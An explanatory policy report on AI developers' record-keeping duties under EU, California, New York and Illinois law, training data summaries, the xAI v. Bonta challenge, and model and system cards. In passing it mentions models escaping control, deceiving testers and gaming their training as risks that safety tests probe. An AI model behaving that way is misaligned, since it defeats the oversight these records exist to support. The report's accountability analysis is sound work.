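# Record-keeping duties for AI developers and accountability for safety

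## What record-keeping duties are and how they are meant to work

A record-keeping duty is a legal or contractual requirement to create, keep, publish or hand over documents or data. Since 2024, lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have placed such duties on companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). The records cover a model's training data, its developer's tests for dangerous abilities, and serious accidents. The American laws work mainly through these records, because developers write their own safety rules and do not need a regulator's approval to release a model. California chose this approach after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He convened an expert group, whose June 2025 report became the basis of a narrower law, SB 53. A California Assembly committee described SB 53 as a "very light-touch" bill that uses transparency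 to secure safety and accountability.

Record-keeping duties are meant to let outsiders establish, after an event, what a developer knew and did, and impose consequences for it. The standard worry is box-ticking, where a company produces a document that formally meets the duty without giving readers usable information or changing its own conduct.

### Who owes the records, and what they are

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers (developers) of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these duties. The state laws on severe risks cover fewer companies. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). The strictest duties apply to frontier developers whose yearly revenue,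 including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. New York and Illinois copied both thresholds and the definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control.

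A training data summary is the public account of training content that Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires. A model card is a short public document on a model's uses, performance and limits. A system card is a longer report that accompanies a major model and includes its safety tests. A safety framework, which the state laws call a "frontier AI framework", is a developer's standing document on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do at each risk level. Regulators can demand a technical file, which is the non-public documentation of a model's design, training and testing.

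Other records are generated automatically. A log is a system's time-ordered record of what it received, produced and did, and a transcript is the log of one run or conversation. An audit trail links a company's logs to records of human decisions, so that an outsider can reconstruct who or what did something, when and on what authority. American courts can reach all of this material through two general rules. The preservation duty requires a company to stop deleting potentially relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Discovery is the stage of the suit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath.

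### The laws and their dates

As of December 2026, only the European and Californian rules are binding. The EU's duty to publish training data summaries began on 2 August 2025, and fines became possible in August 2026, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). California's two laws took effect on 1 January 2026. Law firm bulletins give this date, DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) for SB 53 and Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) for AB 2013, the state's training data law.

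New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, then signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that rewrote it to follow California's approach. The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027 (DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The governor of Illinois signed that state's AI safety law on 6 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*, 2026). It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later (DWT, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

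| Law | Record required | Audience | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Training data summary; technical file | Public (summary); AI Office on request (file) | 2 August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Model documentation; for the riskiest models, a safety framework, a risk report and incident reports | Mainly the AI Office | Voluntary; published July 2025 |
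| California SB 53 | Safety framework; transparency report for each new model; incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Public (framework, transparency report); Office of Emergency Services (the rest) | 1 January 2026 |
| California AB 2013 | Documentation of training data | Public | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in SB 53, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | Public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
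| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Public (audit with redactions); state emergency agency; attorney general | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |

Some of these duties may still change. An executive order from President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in April 2026 DWT thought the New York and California laws could be prime targets. In Europe, a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus has already changed the AI Act. The amendment that the European Commission's *AI Act* page dates to December 2026 bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, and does not affect documentation.

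### Four duties under one word

The word "transparency" covers four duties that a legislature can impose separately: to create a record, keep it, publish it, and hand it over. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write a safety framework on ten listed subjects. If a developer redacts a document it publishes under SB 53, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. The current wording of AB 2013, in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, lists twelve items about training data that a developer must post on its website. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to give its outside auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions.

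A company can satisfy one of these duties and still leave an investigator with very little evidence. SB 53's five-year retention rule covers only what the developer redacted from a published document. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, but the same part of the law sets no retention period for the full assessments, the test logs behind them or what staff wrote to each other about them. The state receives incident reports, but an exemption from California's Public Records Act keeps them from the press and the public. In Illinois, the auditor may read unredacted documents, but the Act entitles the attorney general only to a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

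### From a record to safer conduct

Suppose a developer's testers find, a month before release, that a model gives real help with making a pathogen, and one of them records the result that day. A year later, someone uses the model to cause harm. An investigator obtains the record, which the company still has, and compares it with the company's published report, which described the risk as negligible. A penalty or a lawsuit follows. Executives who can foresee this sequence have a reason to fix the model before release or to delay it. The record-keeping, investigation and penalties are all meant to make people safer by creating this foresight.

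Moderate weakness in each link makes the whole chain a weak deterrent, because the probabilities multiply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a record has a 70 percent chance of existing, and the same independent chance of surviving, of reaching an outsider and of leading to a consequence. All four would happen only about 24 percent of the time. For the same reason, a strong rule on one link, such as a long retention period, achieves little if nobody can obtain the document.

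A record-keeping law can set its own penalties. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include missing documents, materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unreported incidents, and a large developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. The last of these lets a court enforce a policy the company wrote itself, which also gives the company a reason to promise less. The penalties are also small, since $1 million is under 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face one.

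A larger consequence would probably have to come from other law. Neither New York nor Illinois lets private people sue over a breach of its frontier AI law, but both statutes preserve rights and remedies under other law. An injured person could therefore sue under that law and use the records as evidence.

Records can also inform future legislation, even without penalties. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report written with a group under Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as a response to an evidence dilemma, in which early rules may entrench the wrong policy and late ones may leave people exposed. Under the law, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government can check what they disclose. This gives legislators evidence to use when they write the next law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI,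 likewise defends mandated transparency as the right start for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

The two purposes conflict somewhat. A legislature that wants to learn needs candid documents, but a developer that expects its documents to be used as evidence in court has a reason to write guarded ones, or fewer of them.

### Five tests of a record

Whether a given record can support this sequence comes down to five questions.

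1. Did someone who knew the facts make the record at the time? A note from the day of a test is better evidence than a reconstruction. AB 2013 reaches back to systems released since 1 January 2022 but set its first deadline at 1 January 2026, so a developer could lawfully write some of the documentation four years after release.
2. Is it specific enough for someone to prove it false? AB 2013 lets developers give the number of data points in general ranges, and, as Crowell & Moring point out, it leaves the term "high-level" undefined. The state bans on false statements about catastrophic risk have the same soft spot, because a vague sentence is hard to falsify. They also exempt statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.
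3. Does anything protect it from alteration and deletion? Illinois requires a large developer to retain the unredacted audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years. That is a long period, but the developer itself holds the copy.
4. Can an outsider get it? The answer differs for a journalist, a regulator, an auditor and a plaintiff. From SB 53's incident reports the public will get an anonymized yearly digest, the first of them due from 1 January 2027.
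5. Does anything follow if it is false or missing? New York has its scale of penalties. AB 2013 has no compliance mechanism of its own.

Few records do well on all five. Logs are usually strong on timing and detail but hard for outsiders to obtain. Anyone can download a safety framework, but much of it may be too general to contradict.

### Three gaps between disclosure and its purpose

Shen and colleagues, a group at Stanford University, examined disclosure laws on training data and traced their weakness to three gaps.

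They use "specification gap" to mean the gap between a policy's goal and what the policy makes firms disclose. For each goal, they worked out the least disclosure that would serve it. Their scale starts with documents that describe a dataset and moves up to access to the data itself, first as a yes-or-no answer on whether a given text is in the dataset ("membership access"), then a sample, then everything. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained on her book needs membership access, which no policy in their survey mandates. Under AB 2013, she learns whether the datasets include any copyrighted, trademarked or patented data, but for a model trained on much of the internet the answer is almost certain to be yes. The EU's template for training data summaries is more standardized than anything in California, but it also calls for a description of the data and gives her no way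 to look up her book. For some goals, no amount of data disclosure would be enough. For example, an unrepresentative dataset need not produce a biased model, because a developer can give extra weight to underrepresented examples during training.

The enforcement gap has two parts, whether firms publish at all and whether what they publish is true. AB 2013 assigns no agency to enforce publication. Shen and colleagues expect enforcement to run through California's Unfair Competition Law, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. By comparison, EU fines for breaching transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Under the Unfair Competition Law, private claimants must show that the failure to disclose caused them a financial loss, and they can win only an injunction or restitution. But full disclosure may give copyright owners evidence for far larger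 claims, so a developer that compares these risks may sensibly decide to disclose little.

Checking whether a disclosure is true is even harder. A model can retain a text from its training data without reproducing it, and it can complete a passage word for word that was not in that data. Testing a model from outside can therefore miss texts it was trained on or wrongly flag texts it wasn't. American food labels, which inspired much of this legislation, are a discouraging precedent. In random samples from 1994, 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and the two federal agencies responsible for food labels have stopped such sampling.

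Even an accurate, well-enforced disclosure may not change a firm's conduct, a problem known as the impact gap. Readers may not understand the document, or they may have no better product to switch to, since most developers train on as much of the internet as they can. The firm may also respond with mere paperwork, as research on disclosure in other industries has found, for instance by listing thousands of sources in no useful order. Shen and colleagues propose aiming disclosures at journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can interpret them for everyone else.

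Their analysis applies only partly to safety records. They describe the impact gap as depending largely on consumers who choose between products, but the main readers of an incident report or a technical file are officials with legal powers, who can act on what they read even if no rival product exists. The three gaps also leave out timing and preservation. That omission makes sense for a summary that a firm writes for publication, but after-the-fact accountability depends first on these two, because no disclosure rule can recover a test result that nobody wrote down or that the developer deleted before anyone asked for it.

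## Public summaries of training data

Training data summaries are the easiest records to compare between companies, because they are public and every provider in the EU must use the same form. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires the summary to be "sufficiently detailed". Open-source developers must publish one too, although the Act excuses them from some other documentation. The duty exists mainly to help owners of copyright and related rights, who can hardly enforce those rights without knowing who used their work.

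### The European template, field by field

The form comes from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect. The form covers every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning, but not documents that a trained model retrieves while answering a question.

| Field | What the provider must give | What it may leave out |
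|---|---|---|
| Overall size | One of three bands for each type of content | Exact size; the mix of sources |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" one; a general description of the rest | Names of smaller datasets |
| Licensed data | Whether it has licenses from rightsholders, and for which types of content | Who licensed what |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones, if publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names that are not public |
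| Scraped data | Names and behavior of its crawlers (programs that collect web pages); dates; kinds of site; the top 10 percent of domain names by amount of content | The other 90 percent of domains; individual pages and works |
| User data | Whether it trained on conversations with the model or on data from its other services, and which services | Amounts |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models on the market that generated it; information about any others | Amounts |
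| Other sources | A description in words | Amounts |
| Processing | How it respected opt-outs from data mining; how it removed illegal content | Details of its filters; how it selected data to make the model more capable |

The size bands are too broad to give readers much information. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), a factor of 10,000. The top band has no upper limit, so it probably includes most leading models. A public dataset counts as "large" if it exceeds 3 percent of all the public data of its type that the provider used. At most 33 datasets of each type can be large, and a provider that drew evenly on a hundred datasets of one type would not have to name any of them.

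The domain list is more demanding. A developer that scraped ten million domains would have to list a million of them, which would probably include most newspapers but not an illustrator's ten-page portfolio. Small and medium-sized companies may list only 5 percent of domains or 1,000, whichever is lower.

Most of the right-hand column reflects the protection of trade secrets. The Commission required more detail where the information was already public and less where it considered the information commercially sensitive. It excused providers from naming their licensors because those rightsholders are parties to the contracts. That reasoning works for a publisher, but less well for an author whose publisher licensed her book without telling her. Open Future, an advocacy group that had drafted its own blueprint for the template, objected in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the AI Office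 had "watered down" the detail and accepted broad ranges in place of exact dataset sizes and composition.

The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly and can order corrections, but it does not check whether individual works were used to train a model. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a site missing from the domain list. This would come close to the yes-or-no lookup that Shen and colleagues consider the minimum a copyright owner needs.

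A new model's summary is due by the day the model reaches the EU market. If the provider keeps training the model on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a significant change. Summaries for models on the market before 2 August 2025 are due by 2 August 2027. For these older models, a provider may declare gaps where the information no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve. The concession is realistic, though it favors companies that kept poor records. Fines of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, became possible only on 2 August 2026.

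### How researchers graded the summaries

The Commission gave readers no way to judge whether a summary is good enough, so Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), researchers at Mozilla and Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, developed one in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They searched 15 years of research on the quality of technical documents and chose six qualities, which they combined into two scores. The transparency score covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness score covers accessibility and comprehension, meaning whether readers can find the document and understand it well enough to act on it. The full scheme has 242 metrics, including 46 for scraped data and 14 for user data.

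Graders without access to the training data can check a provider's answers only against other public information. A high score therefore means that the provider completed the form well, but is much weaker evidence that the answers are true.

By 12 January 2026 the researchers had found only five summaries, after what they describe as an exhaustive search. Four passed, and the one for Microsoft's Phi failed. The summary for Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, earned straight A's. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz pointed out in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that none of the five came from a leading laboratory. They fairly concluded that cost was no excuse for OpenAI, Google or xAI if small teams could complete the form.

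In early December 2026, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running tally kept by the AI Accountability Lab, listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. Seven had an A+ for usefulness, all from smaller developers such as Pleias, Bria AI and the Swiss AI Initiative. OpenAI's six graded summaries all received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's eight received C or C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Google's two received C+ for transparency and C for usefulness. Of the 64 graded summaries, 27 scored D+ or lower for usefulness.

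The tracker also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which the researchers could not find one, including Claude Opus 4.5, Sora 2 and several versions of Gemini. The lab calls this analysis preliminary. The true number of breaches may be lower because some summaries may be hard to find, and a provider can cover several models with one summary if the content is identical. OpenAI, for example, published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is a modified version of Luna, OpenAI may not owe a full second summary, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is.

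Finding the documents took a lot of manual work. The lab came across Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's pages almost by accident, and OpenAI had put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, not with its model documentation. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Recommendations*, propose the obvious fix, a central portal run by the AI Office. It would also show at a glance which models lack a summary.

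### What a publisher can do with a summary

Suppose a newspaper publisher wants to know whether a developer trained a model on its articles. Blankvoort and colleagues judged that the Apertus summary clearly meets the Act's standard, which requires the name of each large public dataset and a link if one exists. The publisher can follow such a link, download the dataset and search it for its own articles. A match would be specific enough to raise with the developer or a court, though it would not prove that the developer trained on the articles, which may have been filtered out beforehand.

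The publisher learns much less from OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026). OpenAI ticks the top size band for text, images, audio and video. It names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. OpenAI does not identify which versions of Common Crawl it used, so the publisher cannot tell which of the publisher's pages they contained. The template offers a choice of yes or no on licensed data. OpenAI added and ticked a third box, marked "Other", and noted that its partnerships may include access to non-public archives.

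OpenAI names no specific sites in the field for the most relevant scraped domains, listing only kinds of site, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". This field would help a publisher most, but the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no provider had identified the specific websites it crawled. Uncertainty about the rule's scope may be partly responsible. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* described that uncertainty soon after the template came out.

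The OpenAI summary is still of some practical use because it names the company's crawler, GPTBot, which the publisher can block from collecting future articles. If the publisher kept its old server records, it can also check them for GPTBot visits during the stated collection period, roughly 2018 to December 2025. To learn more, it can ask OpenAI, though the template doesn't require OpenAI to answer, or sue and seek the training data through discovery.

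Other large developers' summaries had different gaps. In its August review, the lab criticized Google for covering whole families of models with one document, even where it had trained them differently, and Mistral for not naming its crawler. Anthropic wrote that it had collected "some data" up to a given date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain filters. Nobody could prove either statement false. The lab concluded that most providers were trying to "box-tick" their way out of the duty. The grades support that conclusion about the documents themselves, but they can't show whether a company was being evasive or just cautious about being sued over what it wrote.

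### When the large laboratories published

Before the summer of 2026, the large AI developers described their training data in a paragraph or two of other documents. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, quoted in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, gave a short list of categories. OpenAI dated the first version of its GPT-5.5 summary 29 July 2026, although the model had been on the EU market since 23 April. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July. Three days later, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By 7 August the lab had found 39 summaries, up from five in January.

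The enforcement powers are by far the most likely reason OpenAI published when it did. The duty had been the same for almost a year and the template had been available throughout, but the company published in the last week before it could be fined. Blankvoort and colleagues had suggested in March that developers were exploiting this gap between the duty and its enforcement. The pattern is less clear for other developers. Microsoft has published summaries for Phi-1 and Phi-2, 2023 models whose summaries are not due until August 2027, while many models still lacked a summary months after the powers took effect.

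The threat of fines seems to have had much more effect on whether companies published summaries than on what they disclosed. In August the lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but by December it had also graded summaries from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, a later model, received the same C+ and D+ as the one for GPT-5.5. Better summaries may depend on whether the AI Office rejects weak ones. According to the tracker, which cites the news site Euractiv, the AI Office is investigating compliance with the summary rule. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the first formal requests, which the office sent to providers on 24 August.

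### California's twelve items

AB 2013 lists the topics a developer must cover but provides no official form. The developer must disclose where its datasets came from or who owns them, how they serve the system's purpose, and the number and types of data points they contain. It must also state whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, whether it bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information or aggregate consumer information. Finally, it must disclose any cleaning or processing of the data, the collection period, the dates of first use, and any use of synthetic data.

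*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the law has no company-size threshold and no general exemption for models whose weights anyone can download. It also applies to anyone who substantially modifies someone else's system. It exempts systems used solely for security or for flying aircraft, and defense systems that only federal bodies can use.

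The law is much less demanding about detail and does not expressly require developers to name their crawlers or the domains they scraped. OpenAI posted a single disclosure for its systems as a group, which sorts their data into public material, partnership data, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, also described its data in broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material. At best, a rightsholder learns of a dataset to look into and a range of dates.

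It is unclear whether such answers satisfy the law. The Institute for Law & AI noted in a commentary that the attorney general had not issued guidance on how detailed a "high-level summary" must be or started any enforcement. But the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the rule, so it seems to expect some cases.

### xAI's constitutional challenge

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It made three claims: that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment; that it takes property, in the form of trade secrets, without compensation; and that it is too vague.

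The trade-secret argument rests on the fact that developers compete by selecting and combining data differently. Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta* reports xAI's contention that its datasets are valuable "precisely because they are not public". In its appeal, the company added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. California replied that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified any secret it would have to publish. District Judge Jesus Bernal found xAI's case too abstract at this early stage, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

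xAI has a real difficulty here. It has already published a California disclosure and, according to the AI Accountability Lab's tracker, EU summaries for Grok 4.5 and a voice model, under a template that requires more detail than AB 2013 in several respects. If those documents gave away no secrets, compliance evidently need not destroy any. The company can answer that they are harmless only because they are vague, and that the state might later demand more.

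The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it, and the free-speech dispute is about how strictly judges should examine the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would have to prove that it has a compelling interest and that the law is tightly fitted to it. Few disclosure laws would survive that test. California wants the lenient test that courts apply to factual statements about products. Bernal chose a test between the two, known as *Central Hudson* after a Supreme Court case on commercial speech. It requires that the state have a substantial interest and that the law directly advance that interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

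Even under that test, Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law. xAI had argued that consumers gain nothing from the information, but Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use facts about training data to evaluate a model (excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) makes a broader case for the state, arguing that courts should be lenient with laws that help accurate product information circulate, because the companies otherwise control what anyone knows about their systems.

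California's defense of the law also has a weakness, because its lawyers argue both that the summaries are general enough to be a light burden and that they are informative enough to be useful to buyers. The more general the posted summaries are, the harder it is to defend the second claim. At a hearing in the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest raised the opposite concern, asking the state where its power to demand information would end.

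The court had published no decision by 28 November, and the duty to disclose remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law while the case goes on, and the district court has paused its proceedings until the appeal ends. But the appeals court's choice of test could matter well beyond training data. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a victory for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would probably affect only AB 2013, while a broad First Amendment ruling could threaten the safety documents that SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require companies to publish. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organization filed a brief supporting California, told Transformer that the courts would probably favor the state. Even Bernal's middle test would give companies firmer grounds to sue than the lenient one.

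### What a data summary can show about safety

A summary addresses where data came from, which matters for copyright and privacy. Severe risks depend more on what a model can do, which the template barely covers. Its only field on harmful content concerns material illegal under EU law, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. Providers do not have to report whether they removed legal but hazardous material, such as scientific papers useful for making a pathogen. The instructions also exclude data selection done to increase a model's capability, the choice a safety investigator would most want to examine.

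The summaries can contain little detail even on illegal content. OpenAI writes that its measures for GPT-5.5 "may include" automated filters and matching against known files. The AI Accountability Lab found that xAI's summary for Grok mentioned no measures against child sexual abuse material. If a model later produced such images, an investigator could cite xAI's omission as a small but usable piece of evidence. OpenAI's wording would be almost useless to an investigator, because it does not commit the company to having used any particular filter.

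Supporters of AB 2013 cite a case in which researchers discovered child sexual abuse material in a dataset used to train one of the first popular image generators (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026, *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*). This is a good argument for access to data but a weak one for summaries, because the researchers could look inside the dataset, and a high-level description would not have revealed the images. Summaries could have helped afterwards by showing the public which other models had used the same dataset.

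A summary can also help readers interpret safety tests. If a model saw a published test's questions during training, which is called benchmark contamination, its score may overstate how capable or well behaved it is. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) summarizes a brief to the Ninth Circuit in which AI researchers raised this risk. OpenAI discloses that GPT-5.5's training data runs to February 2026, so readers know to be wary of the model's results on tests that were online before then, although the date doesn't establish that the questions were in the data.

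The field on synthetic data may be the most useful for tracing a fault. OpenAI states that GPT-5.4 generated some of the training data for GPT-5.5. If testers later found a hidden flaw in GPT-5.4, they would have reason to check GPT-5.5 for it too. OpenAI also used specialized internal and third-party models that it does not name, so the list of source models is incomplete.

All these uses depend on the summary being true, and outsiders can more easily confirm an entry than find an omission. Shen and colleagues explain that a tester with a sample of the disclosed data can check whether the developer trained on it by comparing the probability the model assigns to those texts with the probability it assigns to texts that were not in its training data. To detect a source that the developer left out, the tester must first guess what it was. Some facts, such as whether people consented to the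 use of their data, leave no trace in the model. Shen and colleagues expect that challenges to false summaries may have to come from people who know the facts, such as data vendors and the workers who labeled the data. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel that such people could use.

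## Model cards and system cards

Outsiders rely mostly on model cards and system cards to learn what a model does and what its developer tested before release. American developers published these voluntarily until January 2026, when California began requiring frontier developers to publish a minimum version.

### From model card to system card

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed the model card in 2018. They wanted developers to publish a page or two with each model on its intended uses, test results and limits. They also wanted separate results for different groups of people, because a face-analysis model with high average accuracy may still fail often for darker-skinned women. In the same year Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet for datasets, modeled on the specification sheets that come with every electronic component. It is a list of questions for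 a dataset's creators, such as why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and who will maintain it. The European and Californian data summaries cover only part of this.

Both proposals suited models with one narrow job. A chatbot has thousands of uses, and its behavior depends partly on the instructions, filters and tools that the company adds to the model. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta argued for documenting whole systems for these reasons, and published 22 system cards on products such as Instagram's ranking software. OpenAI and Anthropic also call their safety reports on new models system cards. Google still calls its version a model card, and Microsoft publishes "transparency notes".

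Developers have published less technical detail about their models as their safety reporting has grown. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) traces this change at OpenAI, which described GPT-3 in a long research paper but withheld GPT-4's architecture and training compute from that model's technical report. For later models, readers have to piece the information together from system cards, launch posts and web pages.

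### What a card from 2026 contains

System cards now cover a wide range of tests. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed documents from five leading developers and found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety tests. The card described attacks on the model by several outside organizations and tests for biological risk, cyber risk, deception and flattery. Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 added studies of the model's inner workings, its attempts to game its training, and its possible welfare.

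OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, is a useful example because its wording soon led to a legal dispute. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. The table lists the card's main safety statements alongside other common parts of a system card.

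| Statement | What an outsider can test | What rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on public tests of ability | Run the same tests on the released model | That the model had not seen the questions in training |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Try such requests on the released model | Results for versions without safeguards |
| GPT-5.3-Codex: "high" cyber risk | Give the released model hacking tasks | That OpenAI's testers drew out its full ability |
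| GPT-5.3-Codex: no long-range autonomy | Give the released model long tasks | OpenAI's choice of substitute tests; the judgment of its own experts |
| GPT-5.3-Codex: completed the full internal review | Nothing | All of it |
| Findings by outside testers | Read the testers' own report, if they published one | How much time and access they had |

Outsiders can test only the model that the company sells, but the most worrying results often come from earlier versions or versions without safeguards, which the public never gets to use. Once the company changes or withdraws the model, outsiders can no longer repeat even the tests that were possible, so an investigator two years later may have the card but no way to run the model it describes.

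### What researchers found when they counted

In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues published the largest study of the older, shorter kind of card. They analyzed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and checked which sections the developers had filled in. Developers completed the section on training most often, and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. The study provides little evidence about whether what they wrote is true.

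Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names in documents from the five leading developers and 100 cards from Hugging Face. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 different names, and even license terms appeared under eight. A program built to collect developers' stated limits on use, for example, would therefore miss many of them. More than 90 percent of the Hugging Face cards covered architecture, performance measures and computing needs, while about 65 percent covered safety tests, often superficially.

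They then scored the documentation of 50 models. Software searched the web for each item on a checklist, and three language models voted on whether the information was detailed, merely mentioned or absent. The exercise cost less than $3. The documentation lost the most points on deception (148), hallucination (124) and child safety (116), partly because each of those items was worth four points, while many technical items were worth only one or two. But the gaps are still large. Each of the three items was worth 200 points across the 50 models, so developers missed 74 percent of the available points on deception.

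The best-known measurement is the yearly Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades companies on everything they disclose about their main model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources behind the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards. Two researchers scored every item independently, agreed on 89.4 percent, and settled the other 138 by discussion. Companies could then contest their scores, which raised the average by almost ten points.

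The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but this overstates how much companies' conduct changed. Only nine indicators stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and the researchers had reworked the rest, making several stricter. For instance, a company used to earn a point for a general description of its model's abilities, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. The group of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined, and averaged about 21. The paper contains scores in both years for eight of the nine returning companies, and their average fell from about 53 to 47, about a third of the drop in the overall average.

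Some of that smaller fall may also be due to who wrote the reports. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports for the index in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers compiled reports for them from public sources. Across the index, reports the researchers compiled scored about half as high as those companies wrote themselves.

The better evidence of a decline comes from questions researchers asked in both years. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power, and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training dataset. In 2025 neither company answered. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. But IBM's score rose from 64 to 95, so commercial pressure evidently doesn't force every company to be secretive.

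The index also shows that companies disclose more about their models' capabilities than their risks. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability scores help sell models, while risk results can attract lawsuits. Two companies released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat their capability tests. Only IBM did so for risk tests, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

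These scores depend heavily on the grading criteria. xAI was one of the two lowest scorers in the index, with 14 out of 100, yet Mamirov and colleagues ranked it among the best, at about 80 percent. The two teams graded different versions of its Grok model, but the gap probably comes more from their criteria. The index requires many specific facts about data, computing power and customers, while Mamirov and colleagues gave nearly half their points for safety topics and accepted any detailed public text. A company can write at length about safety tests and still disclose almost nothing about how it built the model.

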